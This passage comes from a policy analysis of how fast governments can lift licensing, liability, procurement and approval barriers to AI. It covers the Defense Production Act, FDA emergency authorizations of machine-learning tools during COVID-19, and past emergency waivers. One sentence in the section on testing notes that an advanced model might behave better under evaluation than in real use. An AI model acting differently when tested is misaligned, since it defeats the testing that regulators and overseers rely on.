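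The Defense Production Act defines "national defense" broadly enough to include energy production, critical infrastructure, homeland security and space (quoted in Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*). In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that administrations of both parties keep stretching the term to subsidize industries they favor.

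Recent energy projects support that complaint. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in October the government announced $42 million in DPA money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The Energy Department relied on a presidential finding that natural gas capacity was critical to defense, but officials often also promoted such projects as a way to cut energy costs. A president could probably present an economic problem involving AI as a defense problem in the same way.

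The Defense Production Act would help with only some barriers, because it provides money and priority, and a federal payment does not replace a state permit. A president might use the act to make an AI company serve the Defense Department first, but not to let its model prescribe drugs in Ohio. The act has already come up in a dispute over AI, which the Associated Press covered in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). The obstacle in that dispute was a company's reluctance rather than a licensing law, as Anthropic's chief executive had ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI.

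The act also gives companies a defense against claims for damages that result from obeying a DPA order. This defense most clearly helps a company whose other customers sue over late deliveries, and its value against injury claims is less certain. The section that provides it is one of the few in the act that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

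The rest of the DPA expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. The latest extension, whose text is in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the date from September 30. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that it became law in early September as part of a stopgap funding act. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress has let the powers lapse before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. A president who wanted to use the powers during either gap would have had to wait for Congress.

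A pending House bill would extend the act by five years but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The committee in charge approved it 41–0 in April 2026. If it passes in that form, officials could no longer invoke Title I solely out of fear of a rival, although a president could respond by declaring a national emergency.

The same powers can also create barriers. President Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make AI developers report their safety test results. Bullock and colleagues later considered it one of the most promising existing federal powers for supporting a system to track and license advanced AI, but they concluded that a complete licensing system would need new legislation.

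### Product approval

The FDA can stop enforcing one of its rules even when there is no emergency. Under enforcement discretion, an agency announces that it won't act against certain violations, but the rule stays in force. Courts usually leave such choices alone, following a 1985 Supreme Court decision involving the FDA. The agency has long taken this approach to low-risk health apps, and it could announce a similar policy for diagnostic AI as soon as its leaders agreed to it.

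Declining to enforce a rule is quick, but it gives a hospital little security. The next head of the agency can withdraw the policy, and the product remains unapproved in the meantime, which may matter more to insurers than to the FDA. A federal agency's decision not to enforce also doesn't change state licensing law.

Agencies can also waive rules for particular companies where Congress has allowed it. The federal road safety agency, for example, can exempt up to 2,500 of a manufacturer's vehicles a year from safety standards, for two years at a time. This is one way to put a car without a steering wheel on the road. The manufacturer must apply, and the agency must ask for public comment before it decides. Waivers like this suit a trial better than a national rollout.

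The FDA has a stronger option in a declared emergency, the emergency use authorization under section 564 of the federal drug law, but its triggers concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

### Pressures that fit no trigger

A recession does not normally trigger emergency powers over licensing or medical products, because it is not a war, a disaster or a disease. A rival's technical lead could more plausibly trigger national defense powers, but these mostly cover federal contracts and the promises attached to them, and would not help a governor suspend a prescribing rule. In either case, officials who want to change the rules for ordinary hospitals usually need rulemaking or legislation.

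GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office, sets out the usual steps. An agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, considers them and publishes a final rule. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 if it is a "major" rule with large economic effects. A major rule with a 60-day comment period would take about four months even if officials wrote the proposal overnight and answered every comment in a day.

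Rulemaking usually takes much longer. A 2009 GAO report found that 16 rules took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen that found an average of about two and a half years for economically significant rules, counting from when an agency first listed the rule on its agenda. The Cato Institute found a lower figure, a median of 13 months, but its sample includes some rules that agencies issued almost instantly. Cato also found wide differences between agencies. The agency that runs Medicare typically needed just over a year, while the workplace safety agency's four rules took a decade on average.

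One to four years seems a reasonable starting estimate for a rule on AI that diagnoses patients on its own, with the upper half of that range more likely if doctors or technology companies fight the rule. In the Public Citizen study, rules that began with an early request for views took more than four years on average, though the study did not establish whether the extra step caused the delay or agencies used it for harder questions. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI is a similar early step, but it does not commit the agency to a rule.

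States can be faster. The Texas Workforce Commission (2024), a state labor agency, allows 234 days for a standard rule and 171 if nobody comments. A medical board might follow a similar schedule, but its rules cannot contradict a statute. If a statute reserves prescribing for humans, the legislature has to change it, and the Texas legislature meets in regular session for only 140 days every two years. The governor can call a special session, which could reduce the wait to weeks if enough legislators supported the change.

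Federal agencies can issue a rule without first proposing it and taking public comments if they have "good cause", for example because waiting would be contrary to the public interest. Agencies could use this exception to respond faster to a recession. GAO found that agencies issued 128 of 1,177 major rules without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Of those 128, 55 responded to Covid-19, including some that concerned economic relief, such as loans to small businesses. Outside the pandemic, agencies issued only two to ten major rules a year without a prior proposal. GAO did not judge whether the agencies' claims of good cause were justified, and courts can reject such claims.

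The ordinary rulemaking process also has exceptions for military functions and for federal contracts, loans and grants. The law therefore already allows some selective relaxation, because an agency can often change how it uses or buys AI without the process it would need to change the rules for everyone else.

For the hospital with the diagnostic AI, the kind of crisis matters more than its severity. In an epidemic, the health secretary and the FDA could in theory address the licensing, liability and approval barriers within days, and the county could use its emergency purchasing rules. In a recession, the county might still buy the system quickly, but the hospital would have to wait for a legislature to change the prescribing and malpractice laws before the AI could work alone.

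The lags below are the shortest decision lags that the law allows, counted from when officials accept that they need to act.

| Barrier | Power | Trigger | Fastest lawful lag | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Governor's emergency suspension | Disaster or emergency under state law | Same day | Varies by state; 30 days in Texas unless the governor renews it |
| Licensing and liability | PREP Act declaration | Public health emergency or credible risk of one | Day of publication; immunity can apply retroactively | Date or event that the health secretary chooses |
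| Liability | Indemnity under Public Law 85-804 | National defense need during a declared national emergency | Day the agency head approves it | Six months after the emergency ends; existing promises follow the contract |
| Liability | SAFETY Act | Company's application; covers terrorism claims only | No legal minimum; the target is about 120 days | Five to eight years, renewable |
| Liability | Government contractor defense | Lawsuit over equipment built to government specifications | No official act needed; a court decides later | None |
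| Procurement | Urgent and compelling exception | Delay would seriously injure the government | Same day | Usually one year at most |
| Procurement | Other transaction agreement | Prototype that would help the military | No legal minimum | Set by the agreement |
| Procurement | Defense Production Act, Title I | President considers it necessary for national defense | Same day | December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it |
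| Approval | Enforcement discretion | None | Same day | When the agency changes its policy |
| Approval | Road safety exemption | Manufacturer's application | After public comment; no fixed deadline | Two years, renewable |
| Approval | Emergency use authorization | Declared emergency over a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat | No legal minimum | When the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it |
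| Any federal agency rule | Ordinary rulemaking | None | About four months for a major rule with 60 days of comment; usually one to four years | None, unless the rule sets one |
| Any federal agency rule | Good cause exception | Comment is impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest | Same day | None, unless the rule sets one |
| Any statute | New legislation | None | Days, if the legislature is in session and agrees | Whatever the legislature chooses |

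## Emergency use authorization as a model for fast AI approval

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA allowed at least four machine-learning products through emergency use authorizations, which require weaker evidence than ordinary approval. The dates of those decisions are good evidence of how quickly a regulator can lift a barrier for AI under pressure, although the products were much narrower than an AI that works as a doctor.

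### How section 564 works

The FDA's power to grant emergency use authorization comes from section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, titled *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* in the U.S. Code. Before the FDA can use it, a cabinet secretary normally has to determine that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one. The health secretary can do this for a public health emergency that involves a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent and threatens national security or Americans abroad. The homeland security secretary can do so when there is a heightened risk of attack with such an agent, or can identify one as a "material threat".

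The defense secretary can act on wider grounds, including other agents that pose an "imminently life-threatening and specific risk" to US forces. In July 2026 the secretary relied on a threat that included ordinary firearms and explosives, according to the federal health department's notice *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026).

The health secretary must then declare that the emergency justifies authorizing a given kind of product, which can take weeks. For COVID-19, the secretary made the determination on February 4, 2020, but did not issue a declaration covering medical devices in general until March 24, 49 days later. In the 2026 military case, the declaration took 47 days and covered only drugs for pain. An AI that sorted wounded soldiers by urgency would need another declaration.

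Once the route is open, the FDA can authorize a product if it concludes that four conditions are met. The agent must be able to cause a serious or life-threatening disease. It must be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" in diagnosing, treating or preventing that disease. The product's known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks. There must also be no adequate, approved and available alternative. The FDA considers clinical trials "if available", so it can decide without any.

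The FDA attaches conditions to each authorization. Where feasible, it must make sure that doctors and patients know the main risks, that patients know they may refuse, and that harm is reported. It can restrict who may distribute or use the product, and it can waive the usual rules on manufacturing quality.

An authorization has no fixed end date and lasts until the health secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes it. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA must review each authorization periodically. It may revoke one, but doesn't have to, if the emergency is over, the product no longer meets the criteria, or public safety requires it. After a year, the secretary only has to explain to the company in writing what is holding up ordinary approval.

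The authorization also removes only one barrier. State licensing rules still apply, and immunity from lawsuits comes separately from the PREP Act, through a COVID-19 declaration. HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended that declaration to the end of 2029.

### Four machine-learning products

The lags below run from February 4, 2020, when the health secretary made the determination. Each would be 35 days longer if counted from December 31, 2019, when health authorities in Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases.

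The earliest of the four products reads an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and flags patients whose hearts pump weakly. The FDA first authorized it for Eko Devices on May 11, 2020, 97 days after the start of the emergency. The agency's list of authorizations gives the date as March 15, 2023, but that is when the FDA (2023) reissued the authorization to a new owner, Anumana. The two companies had asked for the transfer in June 2022 and waited 271 days for it, nearly three times as long as the initial 97 days. Emergency procedures evidently don't guarantee speed. The FDA was probably slow because the original authorization was still in force and no patient was waiting for the change.

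The tool had the largest body of evidence of the four. Anumana's *Instructions for Use ECG Low Ejection Fraction Tool (ELEFT)* (2023) reports that, in a test on the past records of 52,870 patients, it identified 83.3 percent of those with weak hearts and correctly ruled out the condition in 84.9 percent of the others. About 41 percent of its positive results were right, because only one patient in nine had the condition. Doctors could use it only for adults with known or suspected COVID-19, when an ultrasound of the heart was not yet available or not called for. In September 2023 Anumana got ordinary clearance for an algorithm with the same purpose. The clearance letter, in FDA's *Low Ejection Fraction AI-ECG Algorithm* (2023), came 23 days after the agency received the application.

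CLEW Medical's software predicts which intensive care patients will need a breathing tube, or drugs to support their circulation, within the next eight hours. The FDA (2020) authorized it on May 26, 2020, after 112 days. Its evidence was much weaker. According to CLEW Medical's instructions for hospitals, *CLEWICU* (2020), the software caught 53.7 percent of the breathing failures in a test on past records, but only 4.7 percent of its breathing alerts were right, or about twenty false alarms for each correct one. The circulation alerts were right 18.5 percent of the time. The FDA's letter had nevertheless listed fewer false alarms among the expected benefits.

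A week after the authorization, CLEW told the FDA that its validation figures needed correcting, and on June 30 the agency approved new performance tables (FDA, 2020).

Hospitals had to use CLEW's software alongside ordinary monitoring, and nobody could advertise it as safe or effective. The FDA did not restrict it to COVID-19 patients, because it thought such a limit would not be feasible in a crowded ward. CLEW had also applied for ordinary clearance on March 18, 2020, and FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2021) records a favorable decision on January 9, 2021. The emergency route saved the company about seven and a half months. But CLEW Medical (2021) announced the clearance as covering predictions of unstable circulation and mentioned the breathing model only when discussing the emergency authorization, so the breathing model, the weaker of the two, seems to have been authorized only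 by the emergency route.

COViage, from the company Dascena, made similar predictions for patients anywhere in a hospital. The FDA (2020) authorized it on September 24, 2020, after 233 days, based on records of COVID-19 patients from three hospitals. HospiMedica's *COVID-19 Machine Learning Algorithm Secures FDA Emergency Use Authorization* reports that it scored 87 percent at ranking patients by their risk of needing a ventilator, against 64 percent for a standard warning score. On this scale, 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect. Some of the limits on COViage were technical. The software ran only if it found a positive COVID-19 test in the patient's record, and only once per hospital stay, even if the patient's condition changed.

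Dascena could get an emergency authorization for COViage four months after CLEW got one for its product, because only an approved product counts as an alternative and CLEW's was not yet approved. After CLEW's product received ordinary clearance in January 2021, the FDA might have asked whether COViage still met the criteria. COViage kept its authorization, perhaps because CLEW's product was only for intensive care.

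The last of the four was an armband from Tiger Tech Solutions, which the FDA (2021) authorized on March 19, 2021, after 409 days. Light sensors measured the pulse for three to five minutes, and a machine-learning model looked for signs of abnormal clotting. *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update*, the FDA's announcement, describes a hospital study of 467 people without symptoms, 69 of whom were infected. The armband flagged 98.6 percent of the infected people and correctly cleared 94.5 percent of the rest. At those rates, about 85 percent of its alarms would be false in a school or airport where one person in a hundred was infected. Staff could use it only on people who had already passed a temperature check, and could not treat the result as a diagnosis.

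The FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs* (2023) still listed all four products in November 2023, six months after the public health emergency expired. According to the FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* (2026), the health secretary decided only in June 2026 to end the device authorizations, which run out on December 26, 2026. If the FDA has accepted a company's application for ordinary permission for review by that date, it does not intend to object to continued distribution while it decides. Eko's tool got its emergency authorization in about three months, and that authorization will have lasted more than six and a half years.

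These lags are only a rough guide to the next emergency. They include the time companies took to build and test their products, and they leave out any applications that the FDA refused or never decided. The four products also gave hospital staff or door screeners another piece of information rather than doing work that the law reserves for doctors, so their makers never had to get past a licensing rule.

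### Hydroxychloroquine and the antibody tests

The FDA moved faster on hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted as a treatment for COVID-19. The health secretary made drugs eligible for emergency authorization on March 27, 2020 (Rural Health Information Hub, *Termination of Declaration Authorizing Emergency Use of Drug and Biological Products*, 2026). The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine the next day, 53 days after the determination. The evidence came mostly from laboratory work and small, poorly controlled studies. The authorization covered supplies from the national stockpile for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial.

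In April the FDA warned that the drugs could cause dangerous heart rhythms. In early June the first results came out from RECOVERY, a randomized British trial. Of 1,542 patients on hydroxychloroquine, 25.7 percent had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5 percent of the 3,132 who received usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but a meaningful benefit was very unlikely. The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, 79 days after issuing it.

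That is fairly quick for a government to admit a mistake, but it depended on a large trial run by British researchers. Even after the revocation, doctors could still prescribe the drug from ordinary supplies, as they could before the authorization, because the FDA had long ago approved it for other diseases.

The problems with antibody tests began on March 16, 2020, 41 days after the determination, when the FDA used its enforcement discretion to let companies sell tests for past infection without authorization. Companies only had to check the accuracy themselves and notify the agency. Dozens did so, and many of the tests were poor. On May 4 the agency gave commercial makers ten business days to apply for emergency authorization. It also required tests to detect antibodies in at least 90 percent of people who had them and to give negative results for at least 95 percent of people who didn't.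 Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device center, later wrote with a colleague that the agency should not have allowed these tests onto the market without reviewing them.

| Product | First allowed | Days after February 4, 2020 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody tests, without authorization | March 16, 2020 | 41 | FDA began requiring authorization on May 4, 2020 |
| Hydroxychloroquine | March 28, 2020 | 53 | FDA revoked it on June 15, 2020 |
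| Eko's heart tool, later Anumana's | May 11, 2020 | 97 | Anumana got ordinary clearance for a similar algorithm in September 2023 |
| CLEW | May 26, 2020 | 112 | Ordinary clearance in January 2021, announced for circulation only |
| COViage | September 24, 2020 | 233 | Emergency authorization ends December 26, 2026 |
| Tiger Tech armband | March 19, 2021 | 409 | Emergency authorization ends December 26, 2026 |

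The FDA reversed only the two fastest of these six decisions, but six cases can't establish a rule, and hydroxychloroquine came with unusual political pressure. The agency never revoked the AI products' authorizations, but that doesn't show that the products worked. The letters for CLEW and Anumana required reports of harm but not a trial of whether patients did better, so a useless tool that did no obvious damage could have kept its authorization for years.

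### What an AI version would need

If a legislature wanted a similar route for the hospital's diagnostic AI that also worked in a recession or a race with China, it would first have to write a new trigger, since section 564 covers neither. A regional shortage of doctors might work, because officials can measure it and it can end. "Competition with China" would be a poor trigger because it has no obvious end, so an authorization based on it might never lapse.

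The route would also need a regulator with enough authority. The FDA has no power over state licensing, so the same law would have to suspend the prescribing rules. No federal agency approves AI lawyers or accountants.

The evidence standard matters most. Under the "may be effective" standard, the FDA authorized software whose breathing alerts were wrong 95 percent of the time. That was tolerable because a nurse or doctor would check each alert, but an AI that treats patients with nobody checking needs a higher standard. It could be tested on past records, then run silently alongside doctors for a few weeks to compare their decisions. The requirement that no adequate alternative be available would also carry over easily, since the AI might qualify in a county with no clinic but not in central Boston.

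The hydroxychloroquine case suggests that reports of harm are not enough to monitor an AI after authorization. Some patients die whatever treatment they get, and a doctor treating one patient can't tell whether a drug or an AI made death slightly more likely. The regulator could have hospitals start using the AI at different times, in random order, and compare results between those that have started and those that haven't. This would add little delay in the first hospitals.

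Finally, the law should set an end date for each authorization. Section 564 leaves the date to officials, who took six years to decide that the COVID-19 device authorizations should end. If an authorization lapsed after a year unless the company produced better evidence, the company would have a reason to collect that evidence.

The provisional license in the Cicero Institute's model bill would meet few of these requirements. It relies on the company's own sworn statement, which makes it worryingly similar to the antibody-test policy of March 2020.

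### Where the comparison breaks down

An emergency authorization is a shortcut through an existing approval system, and most kinds of AI have no such system. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the FDA's system approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a company to test a product and uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. In their account, this is practical for drugs because each drug is a distinct molecule with a known sponsor, regulators can see the trials, and scientists know most of the ways a drug can hurt someone, such as liver damage, which they have measured for decades. Insurers also help, since they generally won't pay for a drug that isn't on an approved list.

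Carpenter and Ezell were writing about proposals to license the most advanced general-purpose models, which would add a legal barrier rather than lift one. Their objections also apply to fast approval, because a shorter review would not help a regulator that already can't judge the product. They don't think approval of such models is impossible, but they note that the drug system took most of a century to build. The 1906 federal drug law let officials act only after a drug was on sale. Federal law began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. A fast takeoff would not give regulators time to learn so gradually.

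The first problem is that the FDA authorizes a product for a specific use, called its indication. COViage had two tasks and seven inputs, but a general-purpose model might diagnose a rash, draft a lawsuit and write malware, so a regulator could not list its uses, let alone weigh the benefits and risks of each. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favors stricter regulation of AI, makes a similar point and concludes that FDA-style review suits particular applications better than the underlying models. The hospital could ask for authorization of its diagnostic system alone. But the FDA gave up on limiting even CLEW's narrow software to the patients who had justified the emergency, and doctors with access to a general model would find many more unauthorized uses for it.

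AI models are also harder to test than drugs. Carpenter and Ezell compare the adversarial testing of AI models to regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, and adversarial testers can likewise miss failures they don't imagine. Unlike a drug, an advanced model might also behave better in a test than in use.

Updates are a more practical obstacle. CLEW needed the FDA's agreement to change its device, and even the corrected performance tables took four weeks. Other changes to an authorized device may need a new authorization. If AI models improved substantially every month, a process that took 97 to 233 days would authorize versions several generations old. Since December 2022 Congress has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the original device. This helps when the company can describe the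 changes in advance, but much less when the next version is a different model with untested abilities. In a year-long takeoff, the hospital might have to choose between a badly outdated authorized AI and a better one it could not legally use.

An emergency authorization also moves much of the testing to after release, when regulators have less control. The AI Now Institute points out that the FDA's power is greatest before a product enters the market. Even in the ordinary drug system, companies often don't finish the follow-up work. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

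The last difference is who bears the risk. A patient offered hydroxychloroquine could refuse it, and the main danger was to that patient's own heart. With AI, the person affected is often not the user and may not know AI was involved. One faulty model could also make the same mistake in a thousand hospitals at once. And no regulator can recall a model that people have already copied to their own computers, whereas the FDA could stop shipping pills from the stockpile.

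## How quickly rules were lifted in past emergencies

The FDA's pandemic decisions cover only one regulator in one emergency, but governments have also suspended rules after attacks, storms, an oil spill and a bank failure. The table below gives the relaxation lag for thirteen cases, which is the number of days from the start of the emergency to the legal act that lifted the rule. For COVID-19, the count starts on the day the US government declared a public health emergency. For the other cases, it starts on the day of the event.

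Many of the cases involve the Jones Act, a 1920 law that reserves shipping between US ports for American-built, American-owned and American-crewed vessels. The law resembles a professional licensing rule. It keeps capable competitors out of a market, the protected industry defends it, and officials can waive it in the interest of national defense.

| Emergency | Start | Legal act | Days | Barrier | Instrument | Did the change last? |
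|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Pearl Harbor | Dec. 7, 1941 | Dec. 18, 1941 | 11 | Procurement: contract law | New statute | Through the war; a similar 1958 law is still in force |
| Northridge earthquake, California | Jan. 17, 1994 | Jan. 17, 1994 | 0 | Procurement: bidding for road repairs | Governor's emergency declaration | Only for the repairs |
| Hurricane Katrina | Aug. 29, 2005 | Aug. 30, 2005 | 1 | Product standards: motor fuel | Standing emergency power | No; ended Sept. 15 |
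| Hurricane Katrina | Aug. 29, 2005 | Sept. 1, 2005 | 3 | Jones Act | Standing emergency power | No; ended Sept. 19 |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers | Sept. 15, 2008 | Oct. 3, 2008 | 18 | Spending limits and procurement | New statute | Two years |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill | Apr. 20, 2010 | June 29, 2010 | 70 | Jones Act | Standing emergency power | Only for seven vessels |
| Hurricane Sandy | Oct. 29, 2012 | Nov. 2, 2012 | 4 | Jones Act | Standing emergency power | About three weeks |
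| Hurricane Harvey | Aug. 25, 2017 | Sept. 8, 2017 | 14 | Jones Act | Standing emergency power | Seven days at first |
| Hurricane Maria | Sept. 20, 2017 | Sept. 28, 2017 | 8 | Jones Act | Standing emergency power | Ten days |
| COVID-19 | Jan. 31, 2020 | Mar. 13, 2020 | 42 | Licensing: doctors from other states | Standing emergency power | Until May 2023 |
| COVID-19 | Jan. 31, 2020 | Mar. 17, 2020 | 46 | Medicare payment for video visits | Standing power that Congress had just widened | Yes; runs to the end of 2027 |
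| Russian invasion of Ukraine | Feb. 24, 2022 | Feb. 28, 2022 | 4 | Procurement: bidding rules | Cabinet resolution | New wartime rules replaced it that autumn |
| US-Israeli war on Iran | Feb. 28, 2026 | Mar. 17, 2026 | 17 | Jones Act | Standing emergency power | Still in force, but narrower since August |

The median lag is 11 days. Only three of the thirteen took longer than three weeks.

### Fast and slow cases

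Officials moved fastest when they already had the power and the problem was simple. In *Remarks by EPA Administrator Johnson* (2005), the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that he had waived fuel standards in four states the day after Hurricane Katrina hit, and that he was now extending the waiver to the rest of the country. Congress had created this waiver power about three weeks before the storm, and this was its first use, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). If Katrina had hit in July, the agency would probably have had to leave the standards in place and choose not to enforce them.

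The law provided no similar waiver power for most other environmental rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Waiver of EPA Regulations* describes a proposal that three Heritage Foundation analysts made two weeks after landfall to waive or repeal rules that might slow the cleanup. Congress never passed a general waiver power for the EPA, so most environmental rules stayed in force after the storm, although one had been lifted in a day.

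Congress can act quickly under enough pressure. Eleven days after Pearl Harbor, it passed the *First War Powers Act, 1941*, which let the president free war agencies from the ordinary law of contracts. The act changed nothing until Roosevelt used it nine days later, on December 27, in an order stating that competitive bidding "need not be required". Shipping rules took longer to lift. The earliest wartime Jones Act waiver identified in *Jones Act Administrative Waivers* (2018), a law review article, dates from March 31, 1942, 114 days after the attack.

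The 2008 bank rescue is a weaker precedent because it mostly gave the Treasury money to spend, although it also let the Treasury secretary waive federal contracting rules. It is more useful as evidence of how pressure moves votes. The House rejected the bill on a Monday, and the Dow Jones share index then had its largest one-day point drop until then, as the law firm Davis Polk recounts in *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008). The bill became law that Friday. Help for homeowners took much longer, and falling house prices never produced a comparable one-day shock. Swagel (2009), an insider's account of the Treasury's response, traces the foreclosure prevention plan that the government adopted in March 2009 to a proposal Treasury staff drafted in October 2007.

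Ukraine also suspended wartime procurement rules faster than it wrote new ones. Four days after the invasion, the cabinet let public bodies buy without the usual bidding. Special rules for buying Ukrainian-made drones, which among other things allowed manufacturers a larger profit, came only in March 2023, about thirteen months into the war. Suspending a rule is easier than designing its replacement, and AI deployment may require new rules, for example to settle who pays for an AI's mistakes.

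Opposition also caused some delay. After Hurricane Maria devastated Puerto Rico, President Trump at first said that many people in the shipping industry did not want the Jones Act lifted. He lifted it within days, under heavy criticism.

### Where to start and stop the clock

*Jones Act Administrative Waivers* shows that most of the 70 days for Deepwater Horizon passed before anyone requested a waiver. The Department of Homeland Security answered each request within ten days. Foreign ships that skimmed oil far from shore did not need a waiver, and fifteen foreign vessels were already helping by mid-June. The seven vessels that got waivers were working to stop the leak, and their operators asked in case they had to change their operations in a way that would break the law.

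A useful record needs several dates for each case: when the pressure began, when someone first asked for relief, when an official signed the act, and when people could rely on it. The researcher should choose the rule for dating the start before seeing the results, because the choice of start date can easily make a government look quick or slow.

Before the pandemic, Medicare generally paid for telehealth (medical visits by phone or video) only if the patient lived in a rural area and traveled to a local clinic to make the call. On March 17, 2020, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, announced in *President Trump Expands Telehealth Benefits for Medicare Beneficiaries During COVID-19 Outbreak* that it would pay for visits from home anywhere in the country. The lag was 4 days counting from the national emergency declaration on March 13, or 46 days counting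 from the public health emergency declaration on January 31, and other starting dates would give other figures.

| Event that starts the clock | Date | Days to March 17, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization (WHO) learns of a pneumonia cluster in Wuhan | Dec. 31, 2019 | 77 |
| US public health emergency begins, according to the later declaration | Jan. 27, 2020 | 50 |
| WHO declares an international emergency | Jan. 30, 2020 | 47 |
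| US health secretary signs the public health emergency | Jan. 31, 2020 | 46 |
| Congress widens the power to waive telehealth rules | Mar. 6, 2020 | 11 |
| President declares a national emergency | Mar. 13, 2020 | 4 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of U.S. Domestic Response to the 2019 Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020) gives the two WHO dates, and mTelehealth's *CMS COVID-19 Telehealth Waiver and Associated Announcements* gives the date of the law.

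The 4-day figure is correct but badly misleading as a forecast, because it covers only the last step, after the president had made the emergency declaration that the law required for the waiver. The 46-day figure is closer to the relaxation lag. It includes 35 days before Congress widened the power and 11 more before the agency used it. Even 46 days leaves out most of the recognition lag, because officials had already spent weeks deciding whether there was an emergency.

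Official dates can hide this. On January 28, 2020, the US health secretary, Alex Azar, told reporters that he was not ready to declare an emergency and would do so "when it's appropriate" (Winsor and Schumaker 2020, *US not ready to declare coronavirus a public health emergency*). Three days later, he signed a declaration that the emergency had existed since January 27, the day before he spoke to reporters (Azar 2020).

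It can be just as hard to tell when a rule was actually lifted. On March 13, 2020, the health secretary waived the requirement that doctors be licensed in the state where they treat patients, provided they had an equivalent license from another state. The Wisconsin Hospital Association pointed out that CMS had not yet explained how this would work (WHA, 2020). The American Hospital Association (AHA) told hospitals in an advisory that the agency had not given doctors a legal way to treat patients in other states by video, and urged the government to fix this at once. The table gives 42 days for this barrier, but a doctor in Iowa who wanted to treat patients in Nebraska still needed Nebraska's permission and may have waited longer.

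### Rules that never fell

The table includes only rules that officials chose to lift, so the median of 11 days applies only to those rules. An estimate of how long a typical rule lasts would also have to account for the rules that officials left in place, which have no end date.

A rule that still stands when the observation ends is "censored", which means the researcher knows it lasted at least that long but not how much longer it will last. Leaving such rules out would make rules seem to end sooner than they do, just as leaving out patients who are still alive at the end of a medical trial would make a disease look deadlier than it is. Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for data like this, whether on rules or patients.

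Suppose ten rules get in the way during an emergency. Six are lifted after 1, 2, 2, 4, 8 and 20 weeks, and four are still in force after a year. The median for the six lifted rules is 3 weeks, halfway between 2 and 4. The median for all ten is 8 weeks, the time by which half had been lifted. The average for all ten can't be calculated, because nobody knows how long the other four will stay in force.

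The usual tool for this is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of rules still standing at time *t*:

S(*t*) = the product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over every date up to *t* on which a rule fell

*d* is the number of rules lifted on that date, and *n* is the number still in force and under observation just before it. In the example, the share is 9/10 after the first week. Two of the remaining nine rules are lifted in the second week, which gives 9/10 × 7/9 = 0.7. The share drops to 0.6 at week 4, 0.5 at week 8 and 0.4 at week 20.

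Simple counting would give the same answer here, since the researcher watched all ten rules until they fell or the year ended. The formula helps when the researcher loses track of some rules early. If the researcher could follow one of the four surviving rules for only three weeks, *n* would be six instead of seven at week 4. The share of rules still standing would be 0.7 × 5/6, or about 0.58, at week 4 and about 0.47 at week 8. The median would still be 8 weeks.

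This method assumes that rules no longer tracked are about as likely to be lifted later as those still being tracked. That assumption often fails in emergencies. If a fuel shortage ends after three weeks, nobody has a reason to waive the fuel rule in the fourth, so the rule survives. Statisticians call the end of the shortage a competing risk. Such risks may matter a great deal for AI, because a short recession could end before a legislature voted on the prescribing rule, whereas rivalry with China would probably continue for years.

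In the example, the rules also became less likely to be lifted as time passed. Three of the ten were lifted in the first two weeks, but of the five still in force after week 8, only one was lifted in the remaining 44 weeks. If real rules followed this pattern, one that outlasted the first two months of a crisis would probably last much longer. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because officials are likely to lift the easiest rules first.

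*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) used survival analysis to study when rich countries adopted restrictions such as school closures. It found that other countries' earlier decisions strongly influenced governments. If the same holds for lifting rules, the first country to let AI practice medicine could lead others to do so sooner. But closing schools in a pandemic is a very different decision from licensing software, and there seems to be no comparable study of governments lifting rules.

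### Missing cases and unreliable counts

The thirteen cases are not a random sample of emergencies. *Jones Act Administrative Waivers* found no record of a general waiver after any hurricane before Katrina, so a complete table would include Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992, as a case in which the rule was apparently never lifted. It would also include refused requests. In September 2005, between the quick waivers for fuel shipments after Katrina and Rita, farm trade groups asked for a waiver covering agricultural products for the rest of the year. The agriculture secretary thought there were enough American ships, and the groups did not get the waiver.

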